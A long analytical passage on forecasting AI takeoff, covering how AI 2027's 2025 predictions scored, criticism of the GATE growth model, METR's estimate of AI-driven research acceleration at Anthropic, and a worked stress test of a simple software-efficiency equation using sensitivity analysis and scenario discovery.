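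The difficulty goes deeper for AI, because a hindcast supports a model's projections only if the same causes are at work in the past and the future, and takeoff models assume that the causes will change as AI takes over research. In an invented example, one model has the world economy growing by 3% a year forever. A second adds a contribution from AI that starts at a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point in 2010 and doubles every year. By 2025 the contribution is about a third of a percentage point, and output in the two models differs by about 0.7%, too little to detect in world GDP figures. In 2030 the economy in the second model grows by more than 13%. Both models would pass a hindcast from 2010 to 2025, so passing doesn't show whether a takeoff is coming, although failing would still count against a model.

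Near-term checks are more useful here, because they can catch the change as it happens.

### How *AI 2027* scored

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events. They calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

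The accuracy of the individual predictions varies a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the 18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached 500 billion dollars in October instead of June. Computing power mostly grew as predicted, although Lifland and Kokotajlo think that no company had yet trained a model with much more computing power than was used for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions held up too, such as that AI assistants would be able to book things online but would struggle to find users.

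The overall score depends on the averaging method. Averages over categories of prediction give 58–66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they chose the method that gives the lower score.

Coding time horizons scored 1.04 when METR's measurements were compared with a central run of the project's April 2025 model, and 0.66 when they were compared with the curve on the project's published graph, which contained an error. Being on pace is also weak support for the model's much-criticised faster-than-exponential curve. After nine months, that curve is only 9% above an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months, although after 30 months it is about 14 times as high. The measurements are far too noisy to detect a 9% difference, since METR's 95% interval for one model released in early 2026 ran from 5.3 to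 66 hours.

AI's uplift to software research also lagged behind the scenario's projection. The main cause was an input, the uplift at the start of 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo now think they overestimated. Their estimate for the end of that year is about the value the scenario started with.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would last from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both estimates assume that the pace stays constant, but the scenario's central claim is that it won't. The 2025 predictions hardly test the takeoff, because they cover a period in which AI was expected to help only a little with research.

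### Dates that moved in both directions

The project has revised its dates four times since it replaced or updated the model behind *AI 2027*.

| Revision | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding three to five years later | Mostly new equations |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New inputs |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
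| November 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that equals the best researchers from about the end of 2028 to 2027 | METR's estimate of AI's effect on research |

Good forecasts can move back and forth, because forecasters who could predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. But shifts of a year or more within a few months suggest that readers should treat any single median as very uncertain.

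In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues changed two important inputs. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. In a simplified calculation, the shorter doubling time has the larger effect. If AI can do one-hour tasks and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon takes 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves only six months more. The doubling time is also based on data, while the required horizon is a judgement. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

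The November revision is harder to classify. Less than three months before METR's report, Kokotajlo's version of the model that Lifland and colleagues use, the most aggressive version, had given a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI by November less than a 4% chance. By keeping only the runs that matched, the group attributed the surprise to the model's inputs. But a surprise that large should also reduce confidence in the equations. For example, someone who was 80% sure of the model, and put the other 20% on a rival that gave the speed-up a 40% chance, should be only about 29% sure of the model after seeing the speed-up.

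Lifland and colleagues partly allowed for this by trying simpler methods. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, AI would equal the best researchers in July or September 2027. Extending the growth in the speedup staff report from AI gives mid-2028, and extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic gives late 2027. The filtered model gives the earliest date, February 2027. The methods agree reasonably well on 2027 or soon after, but they rely heavily on data from one company, so an error in those data could affect most of them.

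### GATE's 23%

GATE's default run projects that world output will grow 23% in 2027. Nobody can check this until the statistics for that year exist, but growth that fast is already hard to defend. In the same run, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is 24% of world output, so world output is about $104 trillion. Growth of 23% would add at least $24 trillion in a year, which is more than China produces.

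The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025) and put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand. Benzell argued that 23% is an average over everybody's work, including mining ore by hand and cleaning houses, and he saw no way for AI to raise output in those jobs that much in two years.

GATE's investment figures can be tested earlier. Its planner spends 24% of world output on AI computing. Actual spending was about 0.2% when GATE came out, so the planner's figure was more than a hundred times too high as a description of 2025. Even a tenfold rise since then would bring actual spending to only about 2%.

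Potlogea and Ho looked for the cause of the gap between GATE's investment figure and reality by switching on optional settings that can lower investment. Making the planner undervalue research barely changed the initial investment. Adding investors' doubts about full automation reduced it to 15% of world output, still far above reality. These two factors therefore can't account for most of the gap. Potlogea and Ho suggest other reasons, such as fear of future taxes and regulation, the unknown cost of robots, and features of the real economy that investors can see but GATE leaves out, though they could not identify the main one.

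They also treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. When a model is off by a factor of a hundred, a flaw in the model is usually the likelier explanation, though underinvestment is possible, given that people earn around $50 trillion a year for work that AI might one day do.

Potlogea and Ho explain that the default's values come from the available evidence and expert opinion, and that its purpose is to show how this type of growth model behaves. In its documentation, Epoch AI likewise recommends GATE for broad patterns and calls the model's numbers "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". This is a reasonable claim about what the model is suited to, but it defends some conclusions better than others. The finding that growth speeds up well before full automation comes largely from the production function, which the investment record doesn't test, whereas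 the finding that much higher investment would pay off comes from the part of the model that has fared worst against events.

Benzell and Fradkin mostly criticise GATE's equations. They found no justification for the curve that relates computing power to automation, or for the assumption that AI already does 10% of tasks. GATE also uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so in the model, trimming a hedge and driving a bus are as substitutable as any other two tasks. Fradkin added that automating a task may do little for output if nobody would otherwise have done it. For example, AI transcribes their podcast, which would probably have no transcript otherwise.

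### Forecasts that were too low

Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7% gain in productivity over ten years is at the other extreme, and productivity statistics can't test it yet. The gain amounts to 0.07 percentage points a year. If productivity growth varies by about one point from year to year for unrelated reasons, it would take roughly 800 years of data to distinguish that gain from zero. But if AI added a full point a year, about five years of data would be enough to reject Acemoglu's estimate.

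The inputs, which predate much of AI's recent progress, are easier to question than the multiplication. To use invented values, if businesses found it profitable to automate all of the exposed fifth of work instead of a quarter of it, and the average saving doubled to 28%, the same calculation would give 5.6%.

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have also tended to be too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated AI most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

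In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 figures Davidson and Epoch AI built on, expected the longest AI time horizon, measured at a 50% success rate, to rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that within weeks METR had estimated a newly released model's time horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was too uncertain to prove her median wrong, but she considered her forecast much too conservative.

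Revenue is less open to dispute than benchmark scores, but it can also mislead. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up even if each company's growth rate stayed the same. For example, if one company earns 10 and triples every year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third. A modeller who fitted an accelerating curve to the total would project growth that neither company had shown.

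### Measuring AI's effect on AI research

Takeoff models depend more on how much AI speeds up AI research than on any of these figures, and outsiders had little direct evidence about this until November 2026. The best evidence now is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a study for which METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

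The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Eighty per cent of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, close to Lifland and colleagues' figure.

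Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR writes that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, two of the inputs that takeoff modellers need most. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could speed up other developers. Partway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

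Anthropic's earlier statement shows how much a modeller's inputs can depend on what a company publishes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". A modeller with only that wording could have entered 1.2 or 1.9. The private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

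As an alternative explanation, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that Anthropic's models may have sped up in late 2025 because of a one-off benefit that OpenAI's had received earlier. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that speed-up. This explanation fits the public scores well. METR's view that AI is the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up relies on evidence that Anthropic withheld, so outsiders can't properly compare the two explanations.

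The shape of the change is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with no lasting acceleration can explain the data from public models, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The shape matters for forecasts because if progress stays at twice the old rate, the next two years will bring as much as four years did at that old rate, or as much as six if the rate doubles again after the first year.

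### What the speed-up says about the equations

METR's estimate can also help test equations, if one accepts it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be going. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Effective compute grows through training compute, at a rate $g_c$, and through better software, at a rate $g_s$. If the total rate doubles while training compute grows as before, software has to supply all of the increase:

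$$\frac{\text{new software rate}}{\text{old software rate}}=2+\frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

Cotra estimates that software progress must speed up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to training compute having contributed 50% to 100% as much as software. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If research effort is the square root of their product, which weights them equally, labour must speed up by the square of the software factor. Allowing for doubt about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra gets a factor of 4 to 9 for labour. Ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster, so the factor needed today may be about 10. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of 12.

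This bears on the argument about bottlenecks, though Cotra does not draw the inference herself. The square-root formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour can at most double research effort, so software progress could not become 2.5 times as fast unless something else also improved. That speed would require an elasticity of about 0.6. If AI accounts for only a 1.7-fold acceleration, an elasticity slightly above 0.5 is enough, and at the low end of METR's range 0.5 is easily enough. AI might also help researchers learn more from each experiment, which would ease the bottleneck without changing the elasticity. This is therefore weak evidence against very tight bottlenecks at today's level of automation.

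It is a bigger problem for GATE, in which AI can speed up research only by making the world richer. With the default exponent of 0.14, doubling the rate of software progress takes 141 times as much research spending. Raising the exponent could make the model match METR's estimate, but research would then produce more effective compute and speed up economic growth, which is already too fast in the model. The comparison is rough, because METR studied one company's benchmark scores and GATE describes the whole world, but changing the exponent alone can't correct both errors. GATE would need an equation in which AI does research directly, and capable AI would have to raise economic output more slowly.

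## A stress test worked through on a small takeoff model

The takeoff equation is simple enough to put through a full stress test by hand, meaning a deliberate search for the changes in assumptions that overturn its conclusion. Software efficiency, $A$, starts at 1 and grows at the rate $g_0A^{\varepsilon}$. Growth speeds up as software improves if $\varepsilon$ is above zero, and slows down if it is below. The conclusion under test is that $A$ rises a thousandfold within ten years. The time this takes is

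$$T=\frac{1-1000^{-\varepsilon}}{\varepsilon g_0}$$

or $\ln(1000)/g_0$ if $\varepsilon$ is zero. In years:

| Starting growth rate | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=-0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_0=1$ | 5.0 | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| $g_0=0.5$ | 10.0 | 13.8 | 29.8 |

The base run uses $g_0=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the conclusion holds with five years to spare. All times calculated from this equation and its variants are illustrative and don't come from any published model.

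### What the run takes from outside

The equation shows only two numbers, but the run depends on at least five other assumptions.

| Assumption | Base run | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting growth rate, $g_0$ | 1 a year ($A$ multiplies by 2.7) | Rounded from a pooled estimate of 0.92 |
| Exponent, $\varepsilon$ | 0.1 | Returns to research of 1.3, with GATE's value for how fast ideas get harder to find |
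| $\varepsilon$ never changes | Yes | Convenience |
| AI does all the research | From the first day | Assumed |
| Jump in pace when AI takes over | None | Assumed |
| Computing power for experiments | Never runs short | Missing from the equation |
| Ceiling on efficiency | None | Missing from the equation |

The pooled estimate of 0.92, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02, comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI. Three of the four estimates in the pool lie between 0.92 and 1.17. The fourth is 0.09, from a study that retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. That study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If computing power stopped growing, such gains might stop too. At a starting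 rate of 0.09, a thousandfold rise takes 55 years even with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1.

The starting rate could also be much higher than 1, because the equation begins when AI takes over all the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that this change alone would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The estimate relies partly on surveys of AI researchers. The base run includes no such jump, so its starting rate is conservative.

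The evidence on $\varepsilon$ consists of estimates of the returns to research. Forethought, a research group, found that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of these returns between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. With GATE's exponent of 0.32 for ideas getting harder to find, these correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.06 to 0.29, whereas GATE's own exponents give −0.18.

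The test varies $g_0$ from 0.5 to 2 and $\varepsilon$ from −0.2 to 0.1. It leaves out higher values of $\varepsilon$ because they only make the conclusion easier to reach, and the test is meant to find cases where the conclusion fails.

### One change at a time, then all together

Halving $g_0$ doubles the time from 5.0 years to just under 10, so the conclusion barely holds. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero instead gives 6.9 years, and the conclusion holds comfortably. With both changes, the time is 13.8 years and the conclusion fails. A modeller who varied only one input at a time would have called the conclusion robust to both changes.

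Halving $g_0$ doubles the time, and setting $\varepsilon$ to zero makes it 1.4 times as long. These factors multiply, so the two changes together make the time 2.8 times as long. Adding the separate delays of 5.0 and 1.9 years to the base run would give only 11.9 years.

Kwa's model with 8 inputs behaves the same way. If software improvements get harder to find almost as fast as Kwa thinks possible, its median date for automating 99% of AI research moves from 2032 to 2034. Slow automation alone moves the median to 2036, but only if software must become about 37 times as efficient for AI's share of the work to rise from 50% to 73%. Dates well after 2036 require both inputs to be unfavourable. Kwa found this by fixing one input at a time and drawing the others at random, which reveals more than leaving them at their central values.

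Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once, then uses a method such as Sobol decomposition to divide up the uncertainty in the result. If $Y$ is 1 when the conclusion holds and 0 when it fails, the first-order Sobol index for an input $x$ is

$$S_x=1-\frac{\text{average variance of } Y \text{ once } x \text{ is known}}{\text{variance of } Y}$$

An index of 0.4 means that learning the exact value of $x$ would remove 40% of the uncertainty, on average. Suppose that every $\varepsilon$ in the takeoff equation's range is equally likely, and that $g_0$ is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The conclusion then holds in 63% of cases. The index is 0.44 for $g_0$ and 0.22 for $\varepsilon$. The remaining third of the uncertainty comes from the interaction between them, because often neither value alone determines whether the conclusion holds.

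Climate modellers have applied the same approach to emissions. In 2017, Giacomo Marangoni and colleagues varied population, income, energy efficiency, fossil fuel supplies and low-carbon technology in six IAMs. Economic growth and the energy used per dollar of output had the largest effects on emissions, with or without climate policy. Inputs also interacted, so varying them separately would have understated some of the effects.

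### A published analysis of takeoff

Tadepalli used Sobol indices to study whether AI progress would keep accelerating if computing power and human staff stayed fixed. In the model, continued acceleration requires two kinds of progress at once. Running AI has to take less computing power, because otherwise the fixed stock of chips can't support a growing number of automated researchers. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks, because otherwise those tasks slow everything else down.

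The test compares both kinds of progress with the growth of research staff, a measure of the effort that past progress required. For efficiency the ratio is

$$r_E=\frac{\text{growth in efficiency}}{\text{growth in research staff}}=\frac{0.92}{0.86}=1.07$$

The equivalent ratio for taking over human tasks is 3.45. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both ratios are above 1, as they are at the central values. But when Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times, the efficiency ratio was above 1 in 56% of draws, the task ratio in 85%, and both in only 49%.

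Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Learning all five other inputs would remove 24%, and the rest depends on how efficiency combines with them. If the model is right, better measurements of efficiency progress are therefore the most useful data to collect.

The growth of AI's time horizon has an index of about zero in this analysis, but the shape of that growth can move dates in the AI Futures Project's model by many years. Both results can be correct, because an index measures an input's importance for one conclusion in one model. Tadepalli uses the time horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, a condition that is usually met easily, so a small change to the time horizon rarely changes the outcome. The AI Futures Project uses it to estimate when coding will be fully automated.

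It also doesn't measure the effect of anything the model omits. Tadepalli's model counts the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments, which the paper acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks has an index of only 0.02, but this doesn't show that bottlenecks hardly matter.

The central result is also fragile, because two defensible choices put the model on opposite sides of the threshold. Dropping the lowest of the four efficiency estimates and rescaling the weights of the rest raises $r_E$ from 1.07 to 1.26. Counting experimental computing as part of research effort, which Tadepalli treats as the upper end of that input's range, lowers it to 0.80.

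### Where the conclusion fails

With only two inputs, it is possible to find the exact boundary between success and failure by setting $T$ to ten years and solving for $g_0$:

$$g_0=\frac{1-1000^{-\varepsilon}}{10\,\varepsilon}$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Lowest starting growth rate at which the conclusion holds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| −0.05 | 0.83 |
| −0.1 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 | 1.49 |
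| −0.3 | 2.31 |

A thousandfold rise over the decade doesn't require explosive growth. At $g_0=1$ it happens for any $\varepsilon$ above about −0.10, even if the growth rate falls throughout the decade. People who disagree about whether growth will explode may therefore agree that the rise will happen, and arguing about the sign of $\varepsilon$ won't settle whether it does.

The size of the missing jump also moves the boundary. If software progress doubles from 0.92 when AI takes over, the conclusion holds for any $\varepsilon$ above −0.25. If it rises eightfold, the median jump, the conclusion holds down to −0.54. Chan and colleagues calculate that returns of 1.2 to 1.9 would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. Matching that speed-up in the takeoff equation requires $\varepsilon g_0$ to be 0.6, for example an $\varepsilon$ of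 0.1 and a starting rate of 6. With those values, a thousandfold rise takes ten months.

Nobody can draw such a boundary for a model with 33 inputs, but scenario discovery can find an approximate one. It comes from robust decision making, a method RAND Corporation researchers developed for choices where people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts run the model thousands of times, mark the runs in which a plan or conclusion fails, and use an algorithm to find a few simple conditions that those runs have in common. One widely used algorithm starts with a box around all the runs. It then repeatedly trims a thin slice from one edge, each time choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining runs.

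Analysts judge a box by its density, the share of runs inside it that fail, and its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains. In the takeoff equation, one simple box is $g_0$ below 1 and $\varepsilon$ below 0. It holds a third of the runs, with a density of 86% and a coverage of 77%. Tightening the second condition to $\varepsilon$ below −0.1 raises the density to nearly 100% but lowers the coverage to 45%. The wider box is more useful as a warning, while the tighter one is more useful for proving that the conclusion can fail.

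In 2014, Julie Rozenberg and colleagues used this kind of search to study how climate researchers might build the SSPs. They ran an IAM many times, rather than starting with storylines, and looked for the inputs that best separated worlds where cutting emissions or adapting is hard from worlds where it is easy. Energy-saving behaviour, equity and how quickly poorer countries catch up mattered most. They struggled to find inputs that defined the middle scenario, SSP2, perhaps because many combinations lead to a middling world.

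### Changing the equation

Varying $g_0$ and $\varepsilon$ never tests the shape of the equation. A fixed supply of computing for experiments is the most important alternative to try. Let AI researchers multiply in step with $A$, and combine them with experimental computing $Z$ at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so that research effort is

$$Y=\frac{2}{1/A+1/Z}$$

The growth rate is then $g_0Y^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, where $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the bottleneck, growth depends on the separate sizes of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as well as on their difference, $\varepsilon=\lambda-\beta$, which was all that mattered before. Every row below uses $g_0=1$ and $\lambda-\beta=0.1$.

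| Equation | Years to a thousandfold rise | Does the conclusion hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | Yes |
| GATE's brake, with a ceiling of 10,000 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Fixed computing, $\lambda=0.2$, $\beta=0.1$ | 8.8 | Yes |
| Fixed computing, $\lambda=0.5$, $\beta=0.4$ | 26.8 | No |
| The same, but computing grows 40% a year | 10.3 | No |
| The same, but computing doubles every year | 7.0 | Yes |

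The two rows with fixed computing have the same $\varepsilon$ but differ by 18 years. When $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both large, ideas quickly get harder to find, so progress depends on a huge increase in research effort, which the bottleneck prevents. Modellers who publish only $\varepsilon$, or only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$, leave out a number needed for this version of the model.

In the less favourable case, the conclusion now depends on whether computing power for experiments grows by more than about 43% a year. Recent growth has been far faster. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, but still by more than 43% a year until around 2050. So the bottleneck overturns a claim about software alone more easily than a claim about what will happen while companies keep buying chips. A chip shortage or a legal limit on computing power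 would make the second claim easier to overturn.

The elasticity of 0.5 is another guess. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted all research computing, their estimate was 2.58, meaning that computing and researchers substitute for each other easily. When they allowed for experiments needing more computing as the largest models grow, it was about zero, meaning that neither can replace the other. With an elasticity of zero, extra AI researchers achieve nothing while computing stays fixed, and the 26.8 years become 37.

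Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can use small experiments to learn what works in the largest models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little about much larger models from small experiments, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve those extrapolations.

Training time could also slow progress. The original equation leaves it out, which matters most for the fastest results. A large training run can take three months or more. That delay hardly matters if a thousandfold rise takes five years. But with an eightfold jump at the start, the equation gives a thousandfold rise in eight months, which is enough time for only two complete runs.

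### Taking away the AI researchers

The base run assumes that AI can do all AI research from the first day. Like carbon removal in climate models, this is a capability that the model depends on but doesn't explain. The stress test drops the assumption, so AI never takes over research from the human staff. If the staff stays the same size, research effort is constant and $\varepsilon$ equals $-\beta$. With GATE's $\beta$ of 0.32, a thousandfold rise takes 25 years.

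Software progress at the pooled rate of 0.92 would reach a thousandfold in seven and a half years, but companies achieved that rate while their research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued for the whole period, a company with 3,000 researchers would end up with nearly two million, more than 600 times as many. Extending the historical trend therefore assumes that research labour keeps growing at this pace, and AI researchers are the only plausible way to sustain that for long.

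The conclusion requires a large amount of automation, but AI doesn't have to replace everybody. In Kwa's model, people always do some of the work, AI never develops better research judgement than people, and doing more of the automated tasks can't replace an unautomated one. In most runs, software still becomes at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035. This is possible because the model also assumes that software efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year (a $g_0$ of 1.6) and that computing power keeps growing.

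### Which observation would decide it

A useful stress test ends with something to watch, and in the takeoff equation the most informative is how the growth rate changes while software becomes ten times as efficient. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, growth is 26% faster at the end of that tenfold gain, and if it is −0.2, growth is 37% slower. With a starting rate of 1, the boundary between the conclusion holding and failing is a slowdown of about 21%. An observer who saw a larger slowdown would expect the conclusion to fail, and would know after about two and a half years instead of ten.

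This works only if AI is already doing all the research and computing isn't a bottleneck. Companies are now also hiring people and buying chips, and both raise the growth rate for reasons unrelated to $\varepsilon$. To separate these effects, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers. They also want data on efficiency gains and the share of research contributions that AI produces. They argue that governments should consider making such reports compulsory.

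METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. If software progress now runs at twice the starting rate of 0.92, a thousandfold rise takes 7.5 years instead of 15, even with GATE's $\varepsilon$ of −0.18. The estimate supports raising $g_0$ but does not measure it, because it covers only one company, whose progress still benefits from new chips and staff.

Modellers can also say in advance which observations would change their forecasts. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing at least fourfold in 2026 would be evidence for earlier dates, and twofold or less for later ones. He expected little evidence about takeoff itself within a year, and thought that disagreements over how to model it mattered more than the value of any input. The fixed-computing result supports the latter view, since two equations with the same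 starting rate and the same $\varepsilon$ can differ by more than 20 years.

### Running the test on the public models

Outsiders can run much of this test on GATE and the AI Futures Project's model, because both have websites where anyone can change the inputs.

| Step | GATE | AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|---|
| Vary one input | Yes | Yes; the main sliders control the most influential inputs |
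| Vary inputs together | By hand | By hand; the group publishes results from many random draws |
| Find a boundary | By repeated runs | By repeated runs |
| Change an equation | Only through built-in options | Only through built-in options, such as the shape of the time-horizon trend |
| Remove a later solution | Workers' immediate re-employment | Harder, because the model assumes AI will eventually automate all coding |

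GATE users can make it more expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly, change how easily tasks substitute for one another, or limit the size of training runs to simulate regulation, but they can't let AI do research directly. *GATE* encourages users to try a range of settings but warns that sensitivity analysis can't fully address the model's structural limits.

The solver errors that Epoch AI warns about affect only some ranges of inputs, but a search for failures tends to push inputs towards extreme values. Users should therefore repeat any run near an apparent boundary with slightly different settings, to check that a solver error didn't cause the apparent failure of the conclusion.

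Davidson's older takeoff model also has a public website, where Epoch AI reports results from 10,000 random draws and from a second set with a more aggressive range for the computing needed to automate all tasks. The site ranks the inputs by importance, using what Epoch AI calls a "superficial" sensitivity analysis.

The most revealing published test of the AI Futures Project's model changes an equation so that the time horizon grows exponentially instead of faster than exponentially. With Kokotajlo's inputs, this delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it had recently, the date is 2030. Kokotajlo doubted that his other inputs should stay the same in this test, because the horizon needed to replace all programmers depends on which curve is right.

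The group also broke down the five-year gap between its December 2025 model and the one behind *AI 2027*, using Eli Lifland's median inputs.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it automates coding fully | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Including computing for experiments | About 1 year |

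At least three of the five years come from changes to the equations. Part of the two-year item corrects a mistake in the old model, which left out diminishing returns to software research. Varying the old model's inputs could not have revealed that error or the missing experiments.

Another of the group's results shows why random draws should account for related inputs. Takeoff accelerates at least as strongly as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all runs, but in about 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The group deliberately linked some inputs, so runs in which AI gets better at coding quickly also tend to have fast progress in research judgement. Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently, which is simpler but would misstate the chance of several extreme values occurring together if the inputs are related.

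### What the test can't settle

A stress test covers only the alternatives that somebody thought of. None of the variants above includes a shortage of training data, a war that stops chip production or a government that halts the research. In December 2025 Lifland made a rough allowance for such omissions by setting his median for full automation of coding at mid-2032 instead of the model's late 2030, mainly because of unknown faults in the model and possible data shortages. A similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model had helped, because that model turned out to contain mistakes that made its dates too early. But unknown faults can also make dates too late, and the group's forecasts have since moved earlier.

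The choice of ranges can also decide the result. In the original equation, the conclusion holds in 63% of cases when $\varepsilon$ runs from −0.2 to 0.1. Raising the upper limit to 0.3, which the higher estimates of returns to research would justify, increases this to 78%. Kwa's ranges would also allow an $\varepsilon$ as low as −0.9 if AI researchers supplied all the labour in his equation while computing stayed fixed. With $\varepsilon$ running from −0.9 to 0.1, the conclusion holds in only 20% of cases.

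At −0.9, a thousandfold rise is still 19 years away even with the largest published jump, 32 times the old pace. A critic can therefore reject almost any forecast of fast progress by insisting on wide enough ranges. The same ranges are grounds for rejecting the opposite forecast, that software will not improve a thousandfold in ten years, because it fails in the other 20% of cases.

For this reason, publishing the boundary is more useful than publishing the percentage. The boundary doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks each value is, and readers can compare it with their own estimates. Someone who thinks $g_0$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is between −0.05 and 0.1 can see from the table that the conclusion holds throughout that range. Someone who puts $\varepsilon$ at −0.3 can see that the conclusion requires a starting rate of at least 2.31, and can then ask whether AI's takeover of research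 would produce a rate that high.
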